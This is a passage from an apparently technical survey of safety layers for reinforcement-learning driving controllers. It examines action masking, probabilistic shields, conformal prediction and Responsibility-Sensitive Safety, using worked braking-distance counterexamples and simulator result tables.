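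A driver who behaves differently from the fitted model could cause a crash. If the car approaches at 12.5 m/s and is 10 m behind the blocked vehicle, p is 0.41, which w reduces to about 0.0005. The model therefore predicts that the driver will stay in the lane, since it predicts a lane change only at gaps above about 17 m. But a bolder driver might move over at 10 m. The controller slows the car at 2 m/s², so the car needs 12 m to match the other vehicle's speed and would hit it unless the other driver sped up.

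### Why a survey counts this system as provably safe

Krasowski and colleagues count the lane-changing system in the 2020 conference version of this paper as provably safe, but Wang and Althoff do not. The inclusion rules in Krasowski and colleagues' survey may explain the disagreement. They accept some methods whose proofs need an added assumption, which here would be that every driver follows the regret model. But they also require conformance, and a model that got one in six of a single person's choices wrong does not conform.

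Even with a perfect forecast, the system would have no proof of safety, because the supervisor checks only the next 0.7 s, does not require the car to end in a state from which it can stay safe, and does not check the replacement action. Wang and Althoff's classification is therefore right, and removing this system reduces the survey's list from 47 works to 46, of which 17 concern driving.

### A safety gap that ignores speed

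A layer can assume the worst about other drivers and still use a rule that is too simple. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) studies intersections where parked vehicles or other obstacles block the view. Its layer assumes that a vehicle is travelling at top speed at the nearest point the car cannot see. It also assumes that visible vehicles on crossing lanes accelerate to top speed, that the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop, and that measurements are off by three standard deviations.

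For each action, the layer simulates one step under these assumptions. It accepts the action if, after that step, the car could still stop more than 0.5 m before the area where the paths cross, or leave the intersection with a time gap of more than 0.5 s. Kamran and colleagues say this makes the actions fail-safe under the worst-case assumptions. Wang and Althoff disagree because the constant safety gap "is not formally correct". Kamran and colleagues support the value of 0.5 empirically, reporting that it led to no collisions in training or testing.

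A constant time gap ignores the difference in speed. Suppose the car merges at 4 m/s, 0.6 s (8.4 m) ahead of a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. The rule allows this merge. Even if the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the other vehicle reaches it after 0.93 s, before a driver with a reaction time of 1 s has begun to brake. If both had been travelling at 14 m/s, the gap would not have shrunk.

The layer was still useful for training. The agent received a penalty whenever its action failed the check. After training, it needed 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based policy with the same check and took only slightly longer to cross. Wang and Althoff also find no safety guarantee in a car-following controller by Li, Kalabić and Chu (2018), because it relies on a constant distance and time headway.

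### Assuming that others keep their speed

Wang and Althoff reject the safety guarantee of a highway controller by Xu, Pei and Lv (2020) because the controller calculates its safe distance by assuming constant velocity. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s might change lanes and end up 10 m behind a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. If that vehicle keeps its speed, the car can match it by braking at 8 m/s², which closes the gap by only about 1.6 m. But if both vehicles start braking at 8 m/s² at the same instant, the car stays 5 m/s faster and hits the other vehicle after 2 s.

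Some designers add a margin for changes in speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) describes a controller that masks actions at intersections by projecting every vehicle forward at constant speed, with a fixed uncertainty of 2 m, until the car has finished its manoeuvre. If no action passes, the car waits. Wang and Althoff credit this controller with a probabilistic guarantee.

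A fixed margin covers only smaller accelerations as the forecast gets longer. An acceleration a adds ½at² to the distance a vehicle travels in time t, so a 2 m margin covers an acceleration of 4 m/s² for one second but only 0.25 m/s² for four seconds. Suppose the car needs 3.5 s to clear a junction, and another vehicle is approaching at 10 m/s from 40 m away. The forecast places that vehicle 5 m short of the car's path when the car leaves the junction, so the mask allows the crossing. If the other driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle travels 47 m in that time and can hit the car.

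### A neural forecast of pedestrians

*Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) replaced simple projections with neural networks that have a memory of earlier observations. The car turns left through a crowd of pedestrians at a junction without traffic lights. Its actions are full braking, slowing down and two strengths of acceleration, and it may drive at up to 10 m/s. One network corrects noisy measurements and another predicts where each pedestrian will walk. A mask removes any action that the forecast shows leading to a collision within 0.5 s.

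The researchers tested the system in CARLA at junctions similar to the training junction and at junctions with a different layout. The car hit no pedestrians in either experiment, and the researchers call the approach "collision-free". Wang and Althoff list it as having no safety guarantee because the prediction might be inaccurate.

A single wrong forecast can cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s is 4 m from a pedestrian's crossing point, exactly the distance it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². The pedestrian is 0.6 m from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. If the network predicts that the pedestrian will stop at the kerb, the mask lets the car drive on. Even if the next forecast, 0.1 s later, is right, only 3.2 m remain, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 3.6 m/s despite braking fully.

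A perfect 0.5 s forecast would also be too short at the top speed of 10 m/s, because the car travels 5 m in that time but needs 6.25 m to stop.

### Braking in the path of other traffic

Braking is the most common fallback because it reduces the energy of a crash and is easy to program. An intersection controller by Zhang and colleagues (2022) uses the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Wang and Althoff find that the controller has no safety guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe.

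Suppose the car is crossing a junction at 8 m/s and its front has just reached a lane of cross traffic. It needs another 8 m, or 1 s, to clear the lane. A vehicle 25 m away is approaching at 14 m/s and would arrive after 1.8 s, so the car can safely continue. But if the layer classifies the vehicle as too close and brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops after 4 m, across the lane. The other driver takes 1 s to react, then brakes just as hard, and hits the car at about 4.5 m/s.

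Kamran and colleagues' layer can avoid this mistake because it also considers leaving the intersection. On motorways, the danger may come from behind, so Wang and Althoff's emergency planner uses full acceleration in some situations and full braking in others.

A fallback can also steer. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a three-lane highway. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a drive, to estimate how safe it would be to keep following the current policy. It also evaluates alternatives that combine braking, coasting or light acceleration with small sideways moves. The safeguard takes over if an alternative is better by a set amount and the car is closer to the vehicle ahead than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows.

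In 90,000 simulations with aggressive traffic, the safeguard had a significantly lower collision rate than safeguards that react only to the current state, and it did not intervene more often. But it compares average outcomes over simulated traffic, so it can still choose an action that leads to a crash in a situation to which it assigns a low probability. Cao and colleagues do not claim that it rules out collisions.

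### Filters that also train the policy

More recent work uses a filter's corrections to teach the policy, so that the filter has less to correct later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, describe several such methods:

- **Safety Filtering While Training** (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) examines how filtering and penalties for corrections affect what the agent learns.
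- **CBF-RL** (Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters actions during training and rewards safer behaviour, with the aim that the finished policy drives without a filter.
- **FARL** (Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot manipulation, uses a learned model to predict failures and a learned recovery policy to prevent them.

They also describe SafeFlow (Dai and colleagues, 2025), which imposes safety conditions while a trained policy generates a trajectory, without changing the policy.

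SOAR-Flow, the system by Li, Wang and colleagues, uses a policy that first imitates recorded drives and then continues to learn while driving. At each step, the policy proposes a target point up to 10 m ahead. A filter plans a path towards the target and checks each planned step with barrier functions, which are zero or positive while the car is safe. The plan must also end in a set of states within which a backup controller can keep the car. If the target fails the check, the filter searches for another.

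The policy learns to imitate the filter's corrections. A second network predicts how often the filter will intervene later, and training discourages actions that lead to more interventions. Both influences weaken as the predicted need for corrections falls, so the policy can find faster ways to drive than the filter would choose.

The safety theorem assumes that the filter always finds a valid plan and that the real car falls short of the barrier condition by at most ε per step. It then gives

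h_t ≥ ρᵗh₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

where h_t is the value after t steps and ρ, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly h may fall. If ε is zero, the car stays safe at every control step, though the theorem does not cover the moments in between. If h measures clearance in metres, ρ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1 m, the limit approaches −1 m. Small errors at each step could therefore add up to a collision.

In the MetaDrive simulator, the trained policy completed all its test drives safely with the filter switched off, up from 70% after imitation alone. The filter corrected 0.72% of the trained policy's actions, compared with 3.33% after imitation. But training with the filter on still produced a safety cost of 0.18, or 2.26 in a version that did not learn from corrections. Both should have been zero if the filter's assumptions always held.

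The researchers also tested the system on a real unmanned ground vehicle. Without the filter, the learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a bend with two obstacles that was not used in training. The filter's control method, driving on its own, succeeded in 17 and hit the second obstacle in one recorded run. Li and colleagues describe their safety result as conditional, and this collision shows why the conditions matter even when a controller checks every step.

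## Probabilistic guarantees at intersections

At an intersection, another driver may yield, turn off, hold speed or speed up. Several researchers give each possibility a probability instead of relying on a single forecast, and let the car act only if a collision is unlikely enough.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, built such a controller for left turns at a junction without traffic lights. Before training, a program computes how safe each action is in each situation and stores the results in a table. A safety layer uses the table to mask risky actions during training and deployment.

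### From a driving rule to a table

The requirement comes first. Bouton and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how a sequence of states unfolds. LTL combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time: G (always), F (eventually), U (until) and X (in the next state). The rule "never collide" becomes

G ¬collision

where ¬ means "not". A parked car satisfies this rule, so the left-turn study used

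¬collision U goal

which requires the car to reach its goal and to avoid collisions until then. A drive either satisfies the formula or violates it. The designer adds a threshold λ, the lowest acceptable probability of satisfying it.

The method then divides the junction into a finite number of states, using steps of 2 m for position, 2 m/s for vehicle speed and 1 m/s for pedestrian speed. This produces 204 states for the car, 793 for another vehicle and 145 for a pedestrian. A model of the road users gives the probability P(s′|s, a) of each next state.

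For every state s and action a, the program then computes M(s, a), the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula if the car takes a now and makes the safest choices afterwards. It starts with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and repeats the update

M(s, a) ← Σ P(s′|s, a) · max M(s′, a′)

until the numbers settle. The sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Collision states keep the value 0. The safety layer allows the actions with M(s, a) > λ. If there are none, the car takes the action with the highest M.

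Suppose the car is approaching the junction and the model gives an oncoming driver a 90% chance of holding speed and a 10% chance of speeding up. The middle columns show the highest probability of a safe crossing the car can achieve after each response.

| Action | Driver holds speed | Driver speeds up | M(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.9850 |
| Hold speed | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.9941 |
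| Brake | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

With λ = 0.99, the layer blocks accelerating, and the agent learns which of the other two actions earns more reward. With λ = 0.9999, the car brakes even though no action, including braking, meets the requirement.

### The left-turn study

In the study, the car could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². The simulated driver yielded to pedestrians, followed simple priority rules, and varied the acceleration at random by up to 1 m/s². Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999 and compared four policies over 10,000 simulated drives. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps needed to reach the goal.

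| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00%, 77 steps | 0.00%, 76 steps | 0.00%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| RL with a collision penalty | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| RL with the mask | 0.00%, 17 steps | 0.00%, 22 steps | 0.00%, 28 steps |

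The random policy is the most informative baseline because it had learned nothing and still never crashed, so the protection came from the mask. Training made the masked car three to four times faster. Without the mask, raising the collision penalty did not achieve the same result, because at a penalty of 5 points the car stayed where it started.

Bouton and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.9999 still permits collisions and that more simulations might produce some. Even if the true rate were one collision in 10,000 drives, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 10,000 drives.

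### How far the model can be trusted

As in Chen and colleagues' test, the simulated drivers followed the same model that the safety layer uses, so the results don't show how well the layer would work with real drivers. In the three-action example, suppose that 20% of real drivers speed up instead of 10%. Holding speed then succeeds with a probability of only 98.9%, but the layer still allows it because the probability in the table is 99.4%.

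The grid adds another error, because the layer takes a weighted average of neighbouring grid points for states that fall between them. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 4.5 m to stop from 6 m/s and 8 m from 8 m/s, the next speed in the table. Bouton and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to cover the error, but they do not calculate its size, and a threshold of 0.9999 can barely be raised.

The study also assumes perfect sensing. The controller receives the exact position and speed of everyone at the junction, as well as the other driver's route, which shows in advance whether that driver will turn.

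### Several road users at once

A joint table for the car, another vehicle and a pedestrian would need about 23 million states (204 × 793 × 145). Bouton and colleagues instead computed one table for the vehicle, with about 162,000 states, and one for the pedestrian, with about 30,000. Their layer allows an action only if both tables allow it.

This shortcut can allow an action that leaves the car no safe way out. Suppose that after entering the junction, the car must accelerate to avoid a vehicle from the left and brake to avoid a pedestrian on the far side. Each table allows the car to enter because it assumes the right follow-up action for one road user, but the car cannot accelerate and brake at the same time.

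Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, computed the joint table. It can therefore account for a driver who slows down for a pedestrian and so gives the car time to cross. In busier scenes, the method forms every combination of one vehicle, one pedestrian and one obstacle, looks up each, and uses the lowest probability:

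M(scene, a) = min over combinations i of M(i, a)

Bouton and colleagues warn that the minimum may be too cautious in crowds. It can also be too optimistic. If the car has a 99.5% chance of avoiding each of three vehicles, and the risks are independent, its chance of avoiding all three is 0.995³ = 98.5%. The minimum is still 99.5%, so the action passes a 99% threshold. The method also ignores interactions between vehicles, such as a driver braking because the vehicle ahead brakes. The problem of conflicting follow-ups remains when there are two vehicles or two pedestrians.

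This second system does deal with imperfect sensing. In three of its five test scenarios, the simulated sensors had errors with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, missed 10% of visible road users and sometimes reported ones that did not exist. Buildings could also hide traffic. Five neural networks with a memory of earlier observations estimate where the road users are, and the controller always allows for one more vehicle and one more pedestrian that may appear. It then averages over the five estimates, assuming that sensing will be perfect from the next step on, which makes the result too optimistic.

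The masked policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, but the threshold is no longer a proven limit once the method combines scenes. In the busiest scenario, the masked RL policy crossed about twice as fast as hand-written rules. With a decision every 0.1 s, the computation fell behind real time once there were more than seven cars and one pedestrian.

### A margin around the forecast

The controller in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* needs no table because it masks actions using a constant-speed forecast with an error margin. The margin starts at 2 m and grows with the square of the forecast time, along a curve that Isele and colleagues fitted to real forecast errors. The full controller therefore accounts for more acceleration than a fixed 2 m margin would, and might have blocked the crossing in the earlier example.

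The probability in the guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality, under which the chance of a value k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k² for any distribution. Isele and colleagues halve this limit because only errors in one direction bring a vehicle closer. Halving it is valid only if the errors are symmetric. They then add the limits for m vehicles to get a total of m/(2k²).

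In their example, the position of another vehicle has a standard deviation of 5 m and the margin is three times that, so the limit is 1/(2 × 3²) = 5.6%. They reduce it by assuming that the other driver helps to avoid a crash. If 3 m of the deviation is random and the driver moves 8 m out of the way, the total margin of 23 m is 7.7 times the random deviation, and the limit falls to 0.85%. With four such vehicles, the limit rises to 3.4%. Reaching 0.01% for one vehicle would take a margin of 71 times the random deviation, or 212 m.

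The test results were much better than these limits suggest. While training on 20,000 simulated turns at a T-junction, the car never collided with another vehicle or came closer than 4 m to one. Isele and colleagues also tested the policy on a real car in Mountain View, California, but do not report collision or intervention counts. They describe their safety constraints as weaker than others in the literature because the constraints assume that drivers' behavior follows a known distribution and that drivers do not try to cause a crash.

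### A limit on each action and a limit on the whole drive

Bouton and colleagues' method does not guarantee that the trained policy satisfies the formula with the chosen probability, although they write that the policy does. M(s, a) assumes that the car makes the safest choices after a, but the agent can take another risk at the next step.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of the problem. An agent chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A has no risk, and action B leads to a bad state 10% of the time. The total risk over the four steps must stay within 10%. The shield allows B at each step, because choosing A from then on would keep the remaining risk at 10%. An agent that chooses B every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of reaching a bad state.

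Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because the alternative, blocking actions based on earlier risks, tends to be conservative and hard to compute. The weakness lets the permitted risks add up in Bouton's controller. A crossing in the single-car test took about 22 decisions, so even with a perfect model, λ = 0.9999 only limits the collision risk to 22 × 0.01% = 0.22% per crossing. The actual risk may be far lower, since the agent rarely benefits from taking the full permitted risk at every step.

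The unit matters even more over longer periods:

- **Per decision:** At ten decisions per second, a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. A risk of 0.01% each would allow 3.6 collisions an hour, so the limit is useless by itself.
- **Per crossing:** A car with a risk of 0.01% per crossing and ten crossings an hour has one collision every 1,000 hours on average. At 30 km/h, that is one per 30,000 km, close to the human crash rate in San Francisco that Cornelisse and colleagues cite.
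- **Per year:** For n independent crossings with risk p, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 crossings a day and p = 0.01%, it reaches 52% after a year. With p = 1%, it reaches 63% after only 100 crossings.

*A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) limits the collision probability for each pair of vehicles at each time step, so the risk for a whole crossing grows with the number of pairs and the number of steps.

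### Keeping a risk budget

A shield can limit the risk over a whole drive if it tracks the risk already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk budget q to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed q, and each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state.

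In the four-step example, the agent starts with a risk budget of q = 0.1. If it chooses B, the bad state needs a budget of 1, which uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for the good state, so the agent must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it keeps the full budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the initial budget in both training and deployment if the model's probabilities are correct.

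Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the probability of a crash for every policy and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a car reaches one of two junctions, each with a probability of 50%. Each junction has a risky action that always causes a crash, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action at only one junction meets the limit, whichever junction it is. A shield that leaves both such policies unchanged must allow the risky action at both junctions, so it would also allow a policy that takes it at both and always crashes.

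Heck and colleagues therefore build their shield from recorded choices, adding each one only if the whole shield still meets the limit. The shield may need very many recorded choices before it stops blocking harmless actions.

Other work relaxes the need for a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range for each transition probability from samples and enforces the limit for the worst values in the range. This covers the case where 20% of drivers speed up instead of 10%, as long as the range includes 20%. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget with a learned estimate of danger, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) learns to estimate the chance that a whole manoeuvre will end safely, whereas earlier shields of the same type checked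 only one or a few steps. In navigation tasks in the LogiCity simulator, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance.

### The case for accepting some risk

The main argument for probabilistic guarantees is that absolute guarantees are impractical for some dangers. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors that fail rarely. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but a shield that assumes they always fail allows the agent almost no actions. Similarly, a car that must stay safe even if other drivers ignore the right of way could wait at a junction forever.

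Könighofer and colleagues show the effect in a simulated drone delivery with gusts of wind. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk within 20 steps let the drone fly between buildings. The drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a zero-risk shield, which sent it on a long detour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes a similar case for a valet-parking shield that protects pedestrians. The shield accounts for unlikely events but overrides the car only when the danger passes a threshold, so emergency braking disrupts the drive less.

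The argument is strongest for events that engineers can count, such as sensor faults, and weaker for rare human behaviour. A threshold of 0.9999 is meaningful only if the model is accurate about events that happen once in 10,000 crossings, and engineers have the least data about those.

### Recent planners and conformal prediction

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park et al., 2026) presents a planner for a four-way junction that does not use RL. The planner estimates whether another driver will go straight, turn left or turn right, and forecasts a path for each option, with an error that grows over time. If the most likely option has a collision probability above 1%, the car stops short of that path, or drives on if it has already passed it. In simulation, the planner had no collisions, while two other planners had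 collision rates of 36% and 10%.

The 1% limit does not cover the other options. Suppose the driver has a 95% chance of going straight, which is harmless, and a 5% chance of turning left, which would cause a crash. The total risk is 5%, but the planner checks only the straight path and lets the car go. Xu and colleagues argue that their position uncertainty grows when two options are about equally likely, but this helps little when one option is much more likely than the other.

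Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability (*SafePath*, 2025). It does not require the model's forecast to be correct. The basic method measures the forecast errors in past cases and sorts them. With 99 past errors, a new error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error.

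*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cruise control, mostly with RL policies. Its filter adds a margin based on 500 past one-step errors and a target of 90%. With this filter, the car kept a safe following distance for the whole drive in 94.3% of simulations, compared with 74.4% for a filter that used a single vehicle model and 99.0% for one that checked eight models without the margin. None of the filters allowed a collision.

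The 90% applies to a single 0.1 s step, and a drive lasted up to 500 steps. Even for one step, the proof requires a margin 1.8 times as large as the starting margin in the main test. Zhou and colleagues state that their results do not certify the whole drive.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate over whole driving sessions instead. For each past session, they find the largest amount by which the planner overestimated its clearance from other road users. They rank these errors, choose a high one, and subtract it from the predicted clearance in a new session. With the chosen probability, the actual clearance is at least this reduced value for all evaluated plans in the session at once, as long as the new session comes from the same mix of traffic as the old ones.

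On 300 nuPlan sessions with a target of 90%, the certified clearance was correct in 93.3% to 96.7% of test sessions. Each session contributed only one 4 s plan, so the experiment did not test the claim over a longer drive. Higher targets need far more data. A 99.99% target requires at least 9,999 calibration sessions, because with fewer the method has to subtract an infinite error.

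## Safe-distance rules proved from the braking equations

A probabilistic guarantee depends on an estimate of how often other drivers do something dangerous. When one car follows another, engineers can do without this estimate by assuming the worst case, in which the driver ahead brakes as hard as possible. The equations of motion then give the gap the following car needs. A controller that always keeps this gap cannot run into the car ahead, as long as the assumed braking limits are right.

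### The gap a follower needs

Let the ego car follow a leader, at speeds v_E and v_L. If the leader brakes at b_L until it stops, it travels v_L²/(2b_L). The ego car holds its speed for its reaction time r, covering v_E r, and then needs v_E²/(2b_E) to stop. To end up at least m metres behind the leader, it needs an initial gap of

g ≥ v_E r + v_E²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L) + m

Suppose an ego car travels at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the required margin is 2 m. Once braking, the leader stops in 25 m and the ego car in 56.25 m. A reaction time of 0.1 s adds 3 m, so the required gap is 36.25 m. With a reaction time of 1 s, it is 63.25 m. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, their braking distances cancel, and the required gap falls to 5 m for the 0.1 s reaction time and 32 m for the 1 s reaction time.

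The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens earlier. Such a collision is possible only if the ego car brakes harder than the leader, because otherwise the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Suppose the leader in the example can brake at only 4 m/s², and both drivers brake at the same instant. The stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, so the formula without a margin requires a gap of 6.25 m. But the ego car is faster for the first 2.5 s, long enough to gain 12.5 m on the leader, so it hits the leader while both are still moving.

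### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye made this calculation the core of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. They wanted rules that engineers could prove, so that they would not have to rely on test mileage alone.

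Their safe distance also allows for a follower that is still accelerating, at up to a, when the leader starts to brake:

d_min = v_E r + ½ar² + (v_E + ar)²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L)

or zero if this is negative. Here b_E is the least braking the follower commits to, and b_L is the most it expects from the leader. With a reaction time of 1 s and a = 2 m/s², the cars in the example need 70 m, compared with 61.25 m under the simpler formula without its margin.

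RSS also specifies what the follower must do when the gap becomes too short. For the first r seconds, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b_E or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. A proof by induction over time shows that the follower never hits the leader, provided that the leader never reverses or brakes harder than b_L. Each dangerous period starts at the safe distance, which leaves just enough room for this response, and ends when the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped.

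Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build the full model from five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way by force, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must be able to stop in time, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. If both travel at 15 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during a 0.5 s reaction time, then the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 63.5 m.

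Rules of this kind are easy to combine because the car can calculate the highest acceleration each other vehicle allows it and obey the lowest of these limits. This avoids the conflict in Bouton and colleagues' tables, where the car might have to brake for one road user and accelerate for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that the conflict would return if the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind.

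The follower cannot know how hard the leader is able to brake. Assuming a higher b_L keeps the follower safe behind more leaders but requires longer gaps. In the extreme, the follower treats every leader as a stationary object, and the 5 m gap at 30 m/s grows to 61.25 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. The guarantee therefore depends on an agreement about what counts as reasonable braking, and some cars will be able to brake harder than that.

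### SECRM-2D caps the speed

*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs* (ElSamadisy, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SECRM, a car-following controller. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) added lane changes. Every 0.1 s, the SECRM-2D network selects an acceleration and whether to stay in the lane or move left or right. The reward favors driving close to the highest safe speed, driving smoothly and reaching the lanes on the car's route. It includes no crash penalty because the safety rule limits the actions directly.

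The rule is the gap formula, written for the speed v′ that the car will have after the next step:

g ≥ ½(v_E + v′)r + v′²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L) + m

The controller knows everything in this inequality except v′. Solving the quadratic gives the maximal safe speed:

v_safe = −rb_E/2 + √( (rb_E/2)² − 2b_E( rv_E/2 − v_L²/(2b_L) − g + m ) )

In the example with the fast reaction, a gap of 36.25 m gives a maximum safe speed of exactly 30 m/s. At 37 m the car may accelerate at up to about 2 m/s², and at 36 m it must brake at 0.66 m/s² or harder.

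Shi and colleagues state that the gap stays safe if the car always respects this cap, but they do not show that the car always can. It can, because full braking is always available as a verified action. If one step satisfies the inequality, the gap afterwards is at least v_E²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L) + m for the new speeds, even if the leader brakes fully during that step. Full braking then satisfies the inequality at the next step, because it shortens the car's stopping distance by exactly the distance the car covers, as with the stationary obstacle. In a single lane, the cap therefore keeps the car safe indefinitely.

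### Fitting the network's output into the safe range

The network's output for acceleration is a number x between −3 and 3. The controller maps it onto the range from full braking to a_cap, the highest acceleration that both the safety rule and the engine allow:

acceleration = −b_E + (x + 3)/6 · (a_cap + b_E)

If the engine can deliver 3 m/s², an output of 2.4 produces an acceleration of 1.9 m/s² on an open road. At the example's gap of 36 m, the same output makes the car brake at about 1.4 m/s². This is action masking for a continuous action, and it is simple here because the verified accelerations form a single interval.

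Shi and colleagues also analysed a car that always drives at its maximal safe speed behind a leader with a constant speed w. They prove that, without limits on speed and acceleration, the gap settles at

wr + w²(b_L − b_E)/(2b_L b_E) + m

if it starts close enough to that value. In a simulation with three SECRM-2D cars behind a leader at 25 m/s, the gaps settled at the predicted values.

### Lane changes

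Before the ego car changes lanes, the controller applies the gap formula to the ego car and its new leader, and again to the ego car and its new follower. If either gap is too short, the ego car stays in its lane. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 20 m/s and is about to move in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s, whose driver needs 1 s to react. If both cars can brake equally hard, the gap behind the ego car must be at least 63.25 m.

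Both checks assume that speeds stay constant during the next step. The ego car's acceleration has little effect, since one step at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s raises the gap it needs by only about 1.1 m, which is within the margin. The follower's acceleration matters more. If the follower speeds up at 2 m/s² throughout the 1 s reaction time while the ego car has to brake fully from the moment of the lane change, the 63.25 m gap is too short, and the follower hits the ego car at about 10 m/s. The acceleration term in RSS covers this case.

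The check on the rear gap has another weakness. Shi and colleagues assume that the ego car brakes no harder than any leader, which makes the formula reliable for the gap in front. But after a lane change the ego car is the leader, so the formula is reliable for the rear gap only if the follower brakes no harder than the ego car. Suppose the ego car travels at 25 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², and the follower travels at 30 m/s, reacts in 1 s and can brake at 8 m/s². The formula accepts a rear gap of 10.1 m, but the follower needs 17.1 m to avoid touching the ego car. Assuming weak brakes for the ego car makes the front check safer but the rear check less safe. Designers could fix this by assuming equally weak brakes for the follower.

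### Simulator tests

Shi and colleagues tested SECRM-2D in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a loop road and on a model of a freeway interchange near Toronto. They compared it with four other controllers:

- **IDM+MOBIL** combines two standard models of human driving, one for following and one for changing lanes.
- **Gipps+Greedy** drives at the maximal safe speed when it follows another car, and changes lanes when that would raise its target speed enough.
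- **The PPO policy** is a lane-change policy by Ye and colleagues (2020), trained with penalties for collisions and near-collisions.
- **The exit planner** is an RL system for leaving a freeway in time, which Shi and colleagues used only in the freeway tests.

On the loop, the car drove among 25 other vehicles, or 50 in heavy traffic. In the emergency test, the other vehicles braked as hard as they could to 3 m/s in one part of the loop. On the freeway, the car had to overtake a staggered group of slower vehicles at three spacings. In a separate test, also on the freeway, it had to stop behind braking vehicles that it could not pass. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a crash.

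| Controller | Loop, normal | Loop, heavy | Loop, emergency | Freeway, overtaking (spacing 5 / 10 / 20) | Freeway, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECRM-2D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Gipps+Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% / 15% / 5% | 12% |
| IDM+MOBIL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% / 12% / 3% | 6% |
| PPO policy | 3% | 7% | 21% | 23% / 24% / 16% | 24% |
| Exit planner | – | – | – | 18% / 17% / 5% | 17% |

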